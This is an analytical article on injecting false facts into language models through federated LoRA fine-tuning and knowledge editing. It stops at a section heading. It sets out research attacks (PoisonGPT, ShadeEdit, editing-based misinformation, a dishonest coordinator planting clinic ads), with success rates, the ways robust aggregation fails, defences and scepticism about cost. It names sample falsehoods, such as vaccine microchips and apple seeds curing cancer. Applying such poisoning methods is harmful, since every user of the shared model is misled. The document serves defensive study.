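# False facts in shared language models: injection through federated fine-tuning, the harm it could do and who is exposed

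## Federated fine-tuning and how a model's facts are changed

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations train one language model together while each keeps its data to itself. A language model is a program that predicts text, and what it learns is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Members of a federation share changes to those numbers, but not the patient records, contracts or customer files that produced them. A dishonest member could therefore send in changes that make the shared model give every user false information, such as that an unsafe drug is safe or a failing company is sound, and no other member could inspect the data behind those changes. Researchers have shown something of the kind in simulation, but it is much less clear whether it threatens real federations.

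### The model and its adapter

Training a language model from scratch is too expensive for most hospitals and banks. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, which took 21 days to train on about 1.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) using 2,048 specialised processors. These organisations instead start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, run and alter. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as medical questions with their answers. People can also publish the models they adapt on sites such as Hugging Face, as *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out, so an altered model can spread far beyond whoever altered it.

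Fine-tuning every parameter is still expensive. For a model of 7 billion parameters Wu and colleagues measured a need for about 52 gigabytes of processor memory. Most federations of language models therefore train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the base model fixed. The usual kind takes its name from the paper that introduced it, *LoRA* (2021). Take one of the model's large parameter matrices, W₀. LoRA leaves it alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

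W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, or one for every 128 in W₀. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the method could reduce the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Training normally starts with B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. At the end, the owner adds BA to W₀ and again has a single ordinary model, which runs no slower than before, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains. Downstream users (anyone who relies on the finished model but didn't train it) then receive one block of numbers, with nothing to mark which part came from the federation.

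### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying that data to a data centre. Training runs in rounds, and *ShadeEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) describes the same cycle for language models with adapters. A coordinator (called the "server" in papers) picks some participants ("clients") at random and sends them the current shared model. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for many steps, because sending parameters back and forth takes more resources than computing. It then subtracts the model it received from the one it ended with and returns the difference, called its update. The coordinator combines the updates into a new shared model for the next round.

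Aggregation is the rule for combining. The simplest is an average that gives more weight to participants with more data:

new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the update from participant k, nₖ is the number of examples that participant trained on, and n is the total across all participants selected in that round. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of whole models, which is equivalent.

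The coordinator sends everyone the same model at the start of every round because averaging the parameters of networks that started out different can produce a model that works badly. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but did better than either network alone when they had started from the same ones.

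Suppose five banks with equal amounts of data train one model, and one of its parameters stands at 0.50. Four banks return updates of +0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.02 for that parameter. The fifth wants it at 0.76 and returns +0.26. The five updates add up to 0.30 and average 0.06, so the parameter moves to 0.56. It would have moved to 0.51 if the fifth bank had sent +0.01. The fifth bank has had a real effect, but averaging has kept the parameter far from 0.76. If that bank held half of all the examples instead of a fifth, the parameter would have moved to 0.635.

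In the next round, if the other four banks' data bear on this parameter, their training will tend to move it back. Otherwise they will leave it roughly where it is, and the fifth bank can push it again, starting from 0.56. The example follows a single parameter, whereas a false claim involves a great many, but dilution and repetition work in the same way.

The formula is an approximation for systems that average adapters by averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately. As *RBLA+* (2026) notes, this does not in general give the average of the participants' full changes. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, and one participant has B = 2 and A = 0 while another has B = 0 and A = 2. Both products are zero, so neither participant has changed the model, yet the separate averages are both 1, and their product is 1. Some designs avoid the mismatch by freezing A and averaging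 only B. Plain averaging of adapters is still common, and *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) describes combining plain averaging with adapters as broadly applicable.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of an unusual update. Some rules shrink large updates or add noise, while others trim or drop updates that differ from the rest. If the coordinator of the five banks had taken the middle value of the five updates, the parameter would have moved only to 0.52.

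### What the members gain and what they give up

An organisation with too little data could pool it with others' in one place or train on its own data alone. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts the gathering of sensitive personal data in one place, and its strictest rules cover health records. Training alone produces a weaker model. Wu and colleagues cite a loss of up to 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, compared with federated fine-tuning. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) describes a brain tumour project for which no single site had enough samples. Hospitals could run it once federated learning removed the need to move the data. The TechDispatch also expects the method to ease companies' reluctance to reveal what data they hold. Rival banks might all want a better model of fraud but would not show each other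 their customer lists.

The five banks form a consortium federation, a small group of known organisations, which papers call "cross-silo". The phones McMahan and colleagues describe form a mass-device federation, or "cross-device", with thousands to billions of members. In the averaging formula, one bank in five has a weight of about a fifth, whereas one phone among a million selected phones has a weight of about a millionth, and the coordinator may rarely select it. Phones and similar devices also have only 4 to 12 gigabytes of memory, according to Wu and colleagues, so the consortium is the more natural setting for large language models, even if adapters narrow the gap.

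Because participants keep their data secret, nobody can read the training data as a whole. In an ordinary project, someone can compare sources and throw out a bad one. The European Union's paper says that federated learning rules out such comparisons, and that it may be hard to judge how credible each source is. It suggests substitutes, such as asking participants for statistics about their data or testing whether an update improves the shared model. These look better suited to catching poor data than deliberate falsehoods. A participant whose records were excellent apart from one repeated falsehood would probably pass.

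In the original design, McMahan and colleagues suggested that participants could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor, since the average does not depend on who sent which update. This protects phone owners, but it would also make a dishonest update very hard to trace. They placed participants that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. That was reasonable enough for an experiment in keyboard prediction, but later designers adopted the averaging rule without adding protection against such updates.

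### Facts and counter-facts

A language model contains no list of facts that an attacker could open and amend. Researchers nevertheless find it useful to write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is located in, France). The model "knows" this fact in the sense that, given the subject and the relation, it assigns a high probability to the right object. A counter-fact keeps the subject and the relation and puts in a false object. Chen and colleagues use the example of (vaccines, contain, antigens), which becomes (vaccines, contain, microchips). The change has taken hold when

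P(false object | subject, relation) > P(true object | subject, relation)

and when it does so for more than one wording. The usual test set, called CounterFact, pairs each fact with paraphrases and with neighbours. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives Marseille as a neighbour of Paris: someone who moves Paris to another country in the model, and wants to change nothing else, should still find Marseille in France.

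Ordinary training can change a model's facts with no special technique. Each training step adjusts the parameters to make the training text slightly more probable, whether or not it is true. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on material that included statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. Afterwards, the models rated the false capital above the true one in 95.8 to 100% of direct tests. However, the tests compared only two named candidates and did not measure what the models would write unprompted. A single party also did all the training, so no updates from honest participants diluted the effect.

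Knowledge editing rewrites a small part of the model directly instead of training it on text. Much of the work on it builds on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which examines where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. The researchers ran the model normally on a prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. Then they kept the noise, restored one internal value from the normal run, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single value in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the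 feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time.

ROME, the editing method developed by Meng and colleagues, treats one feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k stands for the subject, and multiplying it by W yields a vector v that carries what the model recalls about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a vector v* that produces the answer "Paris". It then replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ such that Ŵk = v*, while changing the table's other entries as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, ROME succeeded 99.8% of the time and plain fine-tuning of one layer 99.6%, so either method could easily insert a single fact. On a harder set of counterfactuals, Meng and colleagues claimed that ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and left other facts alone, while rival methods failed at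 one or the other.

Editing soon scaled up, and a successor called MEMIT could handle up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* cast doubt on the theory behind the method by reporting surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where an edit works, but an attacker could use the method even if the theory is wrong.

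Researchers developed these methods to correct out-of-date models without retraining them. Chen and colleagues tested their misuse by trying to insert common-sense falsehoods like the one about microchips. With Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, ROME produced the false answer to the standard question in 90% of cases, and fine-tuning one layer did so in 88%. With a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, the figures were 73% and 35%. Models evidently differ considerably in how easily a falsehood can be inserted, so a result for one is weak evidence about another. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker holds the whole model and hands out copies. A participant in a federation can only send updates to someone else's model, though Zhang and colleagues report a simulated attack that uses editing in that setting.

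### What sets a planted claim apart

Most research on planted behaviour concerns backdoors, which need a trigger, a word or pattern that switches the behaviour on. A model with a backdoor might answer the vaccine question correctly and mention microchips only when the question contains some odd phrase. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first such attack to 2017, when researchers used a small patch on an image as the trigger. The false claims discussed here have no trigger, so everyone who asks the question gets the false answer. This makes them more harmful than a backdoor but easier to find, provided a tester thinks to ask the question.

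An attacker may instead want to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and observes that it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. A counter-fact itself barely changes those figures. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false capitals and tested it on more than 14,000 MMLU questions. It scored 4.39 percentage points below the original, but an identical model trained on the true capitals lost nearly as much. The 0.31-point gap between the two was well within chance. A coordinator watching the MMLU score would have seen that training had lowered it, but could not have told from the score that the capitals were false.

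Language models also produce falsehoods that nobody planted, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times and received three different dates, all wrong. They prove that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes, because some facts follow no pattern and turn up too rarely to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Most tests make the problem worse by giving credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

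A planted claim, by contrast, makes the model give the same false answer each time, on a subject it may previously have got right. A user who sees only one answer cannot tell a planted claim from a hallucination. Some checks for hallucination ask a model related questions and look for contradictions, and a well-planted claim would tend to pass them because it is consistent. Telling a lie from an honest mistake is harder still, because a participant whose records contain an unnoticed error will send much the same update as one that wrote the error on purpose.

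### From a dishonest update to a harmed user

Experiments on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of test questions to which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. This rate measures whether the claim got into the model. Several other things must also happen before the claim harms someone outside the federation, and the probabilities multiply. If each of the five steps below happened half the time, given the ones before it, the harm would occur about once in 32 attempts.

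1. A participant acts dishonestly. It may have its own motive, or an intruder may have taken over its machines.
2. The claim enters the shared model, despite the honest updates that dilute it and any robust aggregation.
3. The claim lasts through the remaining rounds and through whatever further training the model receives.
4. Users hear it, because they ask a question that brings it out.
5. Someone acts on it, and does something they would not have done with the true answer.

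## The case that a few participants can mislead every user

Chen and colleagues describe language models as a new channel for spreading information, alongside social media and journals, because people now put their questions to a model directly. In a federation, an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a suspicious model, because all the members get the finished model from a coordinator they trust. If that model does its ordinary work as well as before, nobody has much reason to examine it further.

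A few participants can mislead every user only if their small share of the updates is enough to put the falsehood into the model, passes any checks the coordinator runs, and causes no visible loss of quality. In the earliest work, the attacker altered a whole model and then gave it away, so there were no updates from other participants to dilute the change.

### Altering a model and giving it away

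In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin describe a demonstration by their company, Mithril Security. They took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and used ROME to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". They imagined a school building a history tutor on the model without noticing the misspelling. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company admitted what it had done.

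Huynh and Hardouin argued that ordinary tests would miss such a change. They ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a test of how well a model recognises hateful language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an edit about the moon landing was unlikely to affect a test about hate speech. Anyone who asked the model who first walked on the moon would have caught the change. The company also had a commercial interest in its warning about "shaking entire democracies", since it was promoting its own tool for proving where a model came from. Still, the demonstration showed that a stranger could upload a model with a planted falsehood to a popular site without being stopped by any check there.

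Chen and colleagues extended this single demonstration to an experiment with many falsehoods and five models. They tested each planted claim with three kinds of question. For the claim that vaccines contain microchips, the direct question, which measures efficacy, is "What do vaccines contain?" The reworded question, which measures generalisation, asks what people claim vaccines contain. The related question, which measures portability, asks about "immunizations" to see whether the claim carries over to another name for the same thing. The researchers also separated common falsehoods like this one from specialist ones, such as the claim that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede myelination (the coating of nerve fibres). The results for Llama 3 were as follows.

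| Share of false answers, Llama 3 | Common, ROME | Common, fine-tuning | Specialist, ROME | Specialist, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 90% | 88% | 52% | 67% |
| Reworded question | 70% | 72% | 47% | 62% |
| Related question | 72% | 86% | 29% | 62% |

Specialist falsehoods were harder to plant in this model, and with ROME they seldom carried over to related questions. That matters for professional federations, where the damaging falsehoods would often be specialist ones. The pattern had exceptions, such as Vicuna, another of the five models, where ROME succeeded on the direct question for 80% of specialist falsehoods and 75% of common ones.

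The attacker's answer can be a reasonable response to a reworded question. For example, "microchips" is a reasonable answer to a question about what people claim vaccines contain. This may be why, before any editing, Llama 3 gave the attacker's answer to 10% of the reworded questions about common falsehoods, compared with 1% of the direct ones. The editing still clearly worked, because it raised the figure for reworded questions from 10% to at least 70%.

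The extended version of the study has better evidence on concealment than PoisonGPT had. Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3 four tests of general knowledge and reasoning before and after planting a falsehood, and no average score moved by more than 1.3 percentage points. Edits that corrected a model's mistakes moved the scores at least as much, so a tester couldn't use the scores to tell a harmful edit from a helpful one. Some edits had side effects. When the researchers used ROME to plant one stereotyped sentence about gender, Llama 3 also became more biased in its answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues suspect that people may already have used such edits to plant misinformation in open-weight models, but they give no example. They tested only fairly small models because they lacked computing power.

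### Getting the claim in through a federation

In a federation, an attacker can't distribute an altered model because the coordinator decides which model to distribute. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues published ShadeEdit, a way around this obstacle that they present as the first attack to use model editing in federated fine-tuning.

The attacker controls a few participants, each with only the powers of an ordinary member. The attacker can change their data and training, and can send updates in the rounds when the coordinator selects them. The attacker can't see the other members' data or updates and doesn't know the aggregation rule. The coordinator is honest.

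Zhang and colleagues simulated a federation of ten participants, two of them dishonest, for 20 rounds. In each round the coordinator picked five participants at random. On average, at least one dishonest participant would take part in seven rounds out of nine, or about 15 or 16 of the 20. With equal amounts of data, a single dishonest participant would carry a fifth of the weight in the average, like the fifth bank in the earlier example. Both would take part in about two rounds out of nine and together carry two fifths.

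The researchers used two models with 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama3.2-3B, and two sets of training data. FinGPT has about 77,000 financial examples for training a model to judge whether a text is good or bad news. MedAlpaca has about 34,000 medical questions with answers. Most of the results come from Qwen and the financial data, which the researchers divided unevenly so that each participant held a different mix.

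The researchers planted the false claim that apple seeds cure cancer and, in a separate test, a racist stereotype linking Black people with crime. After training, they asked the shared model the relevant question in 50 different wordings and counted how often it gave the attacker's answer. They repeated this under eight aggregation rules. The attacker's updates resembled ordinary ones closely enough that the coordinator accepted them.

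The table gives the success rate for the apple-seed claim, with three other attacks for comparison. In two of these, the dishonest participants mixed false examples into their training data, which made up 5% of the data in one attack and 20% in the other. Ye and colleagues devised this method to make federated models unsafe. The third attack, in the last column, is a revised version of ROME.

| Aggregation rule | What it does | ShadeEdit | 20% false examples | 5% false examples | Revised ROME |
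|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Offers no protection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extreme values, then averages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Multi-Krum | Keeps the updates closest to the others | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| CRFL | Shrinks changes and adds noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
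| RFLBAT | Groups similar updates and drops outliers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SparseFed | Changes only some parameters each round | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| FLAME | Drops outliers, shrinks the rest and adds noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

ShadeEdit averaged 99.5% across the eight rules, while a model from a clean federation never gave the false answer. The figures for the stereotype were just as high. On the financial tests, the attacked model was about as accurate as a clean one, so a coordinator who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

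The crude method was enough to get the claim into the model, succeeding every time under every rule when 20% of the examples were false. But it also made the model noticeably worse at the financial task, and Zhang and colleagues expect that honest participants would probably reject such a model. With 5% false examples, the model kept more of its accuracy, but success averaged only about 68%. Zhang and colleagues claim that ShadeEdit frees the attacker from having to choose between success and concealment.

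The size of this advantage depends on whether anyone would notice the loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues could see it because they had also trained a clean model. A federation that trains its model once has no clean model to compare against, and its members might blame a moderate loss on a hard task or poor data. An attacker with no special skill might therefore do better in practice than the paper suggests.

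In the 5% attack, five of the seven protective rules let the claim through more often than plain averaging did, and FLAME raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 96%. This may be because honest participants with unusual data also send unusual updates, and if a rule discards some of those, the remaining dishonest updates count for more. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the smaller differences could be chance. The revised ROME, by contrast, worked 94% of the time under plain averaging but never under the median, Multi-Krum or FLAME. Robust aggregation can therefore stop some attackers, but a coordinator can't assume that it will stop one who has prepared for it.

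When Zhang and colleagues switched to the Llama model, or kept Qwen and switched to the medical data, ShadeEdit still succeeded at least 96% of the time under each of the four rules they tried. A single dishonest participant out of ten could also plant the claim, although Zhang and colleagues tested this only under plain averaging. The attacker could also plant five false claims in the same model. The later claims slightly lowered the success rate of the first, which still reached more than 85%, while the other four came close to 100% within a few rounds.

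Other researchers have found related weaknesses. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dishonest minority of participants in federated training could greatly increase a model's factual errors while its answers stayed fluent. The attack corrupted answers in general rather than planting one chosen falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that, outside federated training, one ordinary user's ratings of a chatbot's answers could plant false claims, including false financial news, that the model then repeated to everyone. The models had 7 billion parameters, and in the tests with invented creatures this one user supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, far more than one person would contribute to a popular service.

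### What the 99.5% rests on

The average of 99.5% appears to describe a single false claim. Zhang and colleagues name only one, about apple seeds, and its eight scores (seven of 1.00 and one of 0.96) average exactly 0.995. The scores for every attack in their main table are also multiples of 0.02, as 50 questions about one claim would produce, whereas averages over several claims would usually fall between those multiples. The main result therefore covers 400 answers but probably only one falsehood, and the 50 rewordings are too alike to count as independent tests. Chen and colleagues found large differences between kinds of falsehood, so generalising from one is risky. The experiment with five claims helps, but it is much smaller than the tests of 10,000 facts that developers of editing methods have used.

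One of the eight rules is plain averaging, which is not a defence, so ShadeEdit got past seven defences rather than the eight "robust" ones mentioned in the paper's summary. Leaving out plain averaging hardly changes the average result. A bigger problem is that the paper reports one figure for each setting, with no range across repeated runs. Results could vary because the coordinator picks participants at random. An attacker might not be picked for several of the last rounds, which would give honest updates time to weaken the false claim.

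Apple seeds are also a convenient subject for the attacker. They contain amygdalin, which promoters have long sold as a cancer remedy, so the claim was probably already in the model's training data. The attack also didn't have to displace a true answer, because apple seeds don't cure anything. Replacing a fact that the model reliably answers correctly, such as the capital of France, might be harder. The wording of the test questions may also have inflated the success rate. In an illustration in the paper, a user asks what people believe apple seeds can cure, and "cancer" is a fair answer to that. The clean model never gave this answer, so the attack certainly changed the model's output, but if other test questions were worded the same way, some of the answers counted as successes were not false.

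The main experiment trained the model on a financial task but planted a medical lie about apple seeds. This may make the attack more alarming, since a federation of banks could end up spreading false health advice, but it probably also made the attacker's job easier. Honest participants who train a model to judge financial news give it no examples about apple seeds, so their updates dilute the false claim without directly contradicting it. A lie about a company whose accounts several members hold would meet more resistance. The experiment with medical data is a closer test of this, and ShadeEdit succeeded 96 to 100% of the time, but honest medical data would also rarely mention apple seeds. Zhang and colleagues did not test a claim that the other participants' data contradicted, and they did not plant a false financial claim, so the financial consequences can only be inferred.

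Their own results also show the attack failing. They varied how similar the participants' data were, from sharply different to nearly alike. Under the median rule, the apple-seed claim's success rate fell steadily as the data became more alike, from 1.00 to 0.96, 0.86 and 0.72. Under Multi-Krum it stayed at 0.98 or above for the first three levels of similarity, then dropped to 0.00 at the highest. Honest participants with similar data presumably send similar updates, which makes a dishonest one easier to spot. Multi-Krum keeps or discards whole updates, which would explain the sudden drop. The median works on one parameter at a time, so it can weaken an update without removing it. Under plain averaging and FLAME, the claim succeeded every time, however similar the data were. The stereotype's success rate never fell below 0.98 under any of the four rules.

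Zhang and colleagues answer that real participants seldom have such similar data. They may be right about many federations, but they offer no measurements from real ones. Hospitals that treat different populations would have quite different data. Banks that have agreed on one task and one record format might differ much less, and a careful consortium could standardise its data further. Whether Multi-Krum stops the attack completely or not at all could then depend on how similar the members' data is, which they may never have measured.

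The experiment's scale also limits what it can show. A model with 3 billion parameters is small, and although Zhang and colleagues announce results for versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion, they publish no figures for them. The federation was simulated, with no contracts, no staff checking the model and no consequences for a member caught cheating. The measurements also stop when the attack ends, except in one test, where most of the effect on the apple-seed claim disappeared after the dishonest participants had left. The experiment does establish that two ordinary members out of ten, with no knowledge of the coordinator's defences, can be enough to change the answers a small shared model gives every user.

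### When the coordinator is dishonest

All of this assumes that the coordinator is honest. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) describes a scenario in which a cloud company runs the federation and secretly works with an outside business. The company follows the rules of training but alters the combined model just before release so that its answers include advertisements.

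The researchers trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, mental-health and legal questions, usually with four honest participants. When a patient's question ended with a request for a clinic, the altered model answered the question and recommended a particular clinic. In the main tests, this advertisement appeared in 88 to 100% of such answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 75 to 100% from Qwen3-8B. Without the request, the altered models answered about as well as clean ones. The answers with advertisements were worse. On one set of medical questions, another language model rated them 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.7 for a clean model's answers.

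Unlike the claim about apple seeds, the advertisement needs a trigger, but the trigger is a request patients might well make, so many could set it off without meaning to. Llama's advertisement still appeared in 84 to 92% of answers when the researchers varied the wording of the request. The clinic might be good, so the recommendation isn't necessarily false, but the harm is that the patient mistakes a paid promotion for impartial advice. The motive is clearer than in the apple-seed experiment, because a clinic would pay for new patients.

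Robust aggregation offers no protection here because the coordinator runs the aggregation. Zhu and colleagues also tried secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator see only the sum of the participants' updates. The attack still worked in 98 to 100% of cases, because secure aggregation does not stop the coordinator from changing the finished model.

When participants trained the finished model a little more on their own data, the advertisement's success rate fell from 95% to 42% after 40 steps and to 8% after 100, with five questions and answers in each step. A hospital that adapts the shared model to its own patients might therefore remove most of the advertising without knowing about it, but a clinic that uses the model unchanged would pass it on.

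Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest coordinator often has simpler options, such as editing the model directly or changing the hidden instructions or reference documents that a service supplies with each question. Their method may therefore never be used much, but the simpler options make the coordinator more dangerous than any single participant. A participant's falsehood has to survive being combined with the other members' updates under the aggregation rule, while the coordinator can add one afterwards.

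## The case that real federations are hard to corrupt

In the ShadeEdit simulation, two of the ten participants were dishonest from the start, so Zhang and colleagues did not have to explain how an attacker came to control them. Sceptics doubt that anyone could gain control of a large enough share of a real federation. They also doubt that an attacker who could do so would bother, since there are easier ways to put a falsehood into a language model.

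### How many phones an attacker would need

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) detail how hard it is for an attacker to control enough participants. They point out that designers of attacks have assumed control of up to 25% of the participants, and designers of defences up to 50%. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning to train Gboard, its phone keyboard. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

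Buying 250 million phones at about $25 each and breaking their security would cost an attacker over $6 billion. Renting a network of hijacked phones or exploiting a security hole in a popular app might be cheaper, but the attacker would then have to stay hidden from antivirus services and employ engineers to keep up with every change in Google's software. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that such a team could make money more directly by stealing passwords, faking ad clicks or holding data to ransom. An insider at the app's maker might reach a tenth of the phones or more, but could probably also take over the coordinator, and would then not need dishonest participants.

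Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore propose much lower limits. They assume that data poisoning, in which the attacker feeds false data to devices whose software still works as intended, reaches at most 0.1% of participants. For model poisoning, in which the attacker breaks into the devices and sends any update it likes, they allow for only 0.01%, because this is harder. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, not from counts of hijacked phones, so the true figures could be quite different. But even if they were ten times higher, they would be at most 1%, far below 25%.

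The researchers then measured how much damage so few participants could do. They trained small models on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and shopping records (Purchase). The attacker tried only to make each model less accurate. Their introduction gives these results for plain averaging.

| Test | Accuracy with no attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
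|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust". The middle column supports this conclusion better than the last one. The FEMNIST federation had 34,000 participants, so 0.01% is three or four of them, and a loss of ten percentage points is not small when so few participants cause it. Later in the paper, the losses for FEMNIST are about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning, nearly the reverse. Because the figures don't agree, it is probably safest to conclude only that the loss was between two and ten points.

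Much of the protection under plain averaging came from the low odds that a dishonest participant would be selected. Plain averaging does not limit the size of an update, so a single dishonest participant could ruin the model in any round it joined. But the coordinator selected only 50 of the 34,000 participants for each round. With three or four dishonest participants, at least one would take part in about one round in 200, or two or three of the 500 training rounds.

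The scoring method also made the federations look harder to corrupt. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a run could score well even if an attacker ruined the model near the end. That is reasonable for sabotage, because a coordinator who sees accuracy collapse can go back to an earlier version. A planted falsehood barely changes accuracy, so the coordinator would not know which version to restore.

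The results for robust aggregation are more convincing. The simplest rule tested caps the size of each update by shrinking any that are too large. Whether the rule was this cap, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the realistic limits lowered any of the three models' scores by more than about one point. Even with 1% of participants dishonest, the loss was usually below one point. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants sending arbitrary updates, there was no loss with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and a loss of less than five points with the cap. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute also defended effectively against data poisoning.

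The cap also takes little computation. Doubling the number of participants in a round doubles the work it requires, but roughly quadruples the work for Multi-Krum, which compares every update with every other. In 2021, however, Shejwalkar and colleagues knew of no real application that used any rule other than plain averaging. Their strongest results therefore describe how safe those applications could easily have been if they had added a defence like the cap.

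### How much the size of a federation matters

A simplified calculation shows why an attacker's share matters so much. Suppose that dishonest participants hold a share s of the weight in every round. Each sends the change that would take one parameter from its current value all the way to the attacker's target, and everyone else leaves the parameter alone. Each round then closes a fraction s of the remaining distance. After t rounds, this much of the original distance is left:

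distance left = (1 − s)ᵗ

After 20 rounds, an attacker with a 20% share of the federation has 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the distance to the target left to cover. With a 0.1% share, the remaining distance is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%.

A small share makes the attack slow, but it doesn't make it fail. If nobody ever pushed the parameter back, an attacker with 0.1% of the weight would get halfway in 693 rounds, and Shejwalkar and colleagues trained their models for 500 to 1,000. Large federations get more lasting protection when the honest participants' data contradict the falsehood. Suppose that each honest participant's training would move the parameter a tenth of the way back to its original value. The parameter then settles where the two pulls balance, having covered this fraction of the distance to the target:

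distance covered = s / (s + 0.1 × (1 − s))

The table gives both results for federations of different sizes, each with one dishonest member, equal weights and everyone taking part in every round.

| Federation | Attacker's share | Distance left after 20 rounds, no resistance | Rounds to get halfway, no resistance | Distance finally covered, with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 20% | 1% | 4 | 71% |
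| 10 members | 10% | 12% | 7 | 53% |
| 100 members | 1% | 82% | 69 | 9% |
| 1,000 members | 0.1% | 98% | 693 | 1% |
| 10,000 members | 0.01% | 99.8% | 6,932 | 0.1% |

In the ShadeEdit simulation, the dishonest pair's share of the weight varied between rounds but averaged a fifth, as in the first row. The percentages are distances for one parameter, not attack success rates. A false claim depends on many parameters, and a model might start giving the false answer well before all of them reach their targets.

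The last column depends on what the other participants' data contains. If a thousand phone owners often type the name of the French capital, their updates would counteract a lie about it, but those owners might never type anything about a small company's debts. The calculation also assumes that a dishonest participant sends only the change that would take its own copy of the model to the target. Under plain averaging, it could send a change many times larger, and the number of honest participants would then offer little protection. Capping the size of updates restores that protection.

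Research on ordinary training gives another reason not to rely on a small share alone. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a trigger that made language models produce gibberish. According to the AI company Anthropic's own account of the work, the models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and each was trained with 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents. It took 250 documents to plant the trigger, whatever the model's size. The largest model had about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same documents made up a far smaller share of its training data.

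This result fits the version of the calculation without resistance. The trigger was an odd phrase that honest text would hardly ever contain, so the clean documents did not counteract what the model learned about it. They would counteract a falsehood about a well-known fact more strongly. The experiment also did not involve a federation, but it makes it harder to argue that an attacker with a tiny share must be harmless.

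### Banks, hospitals and their contracts

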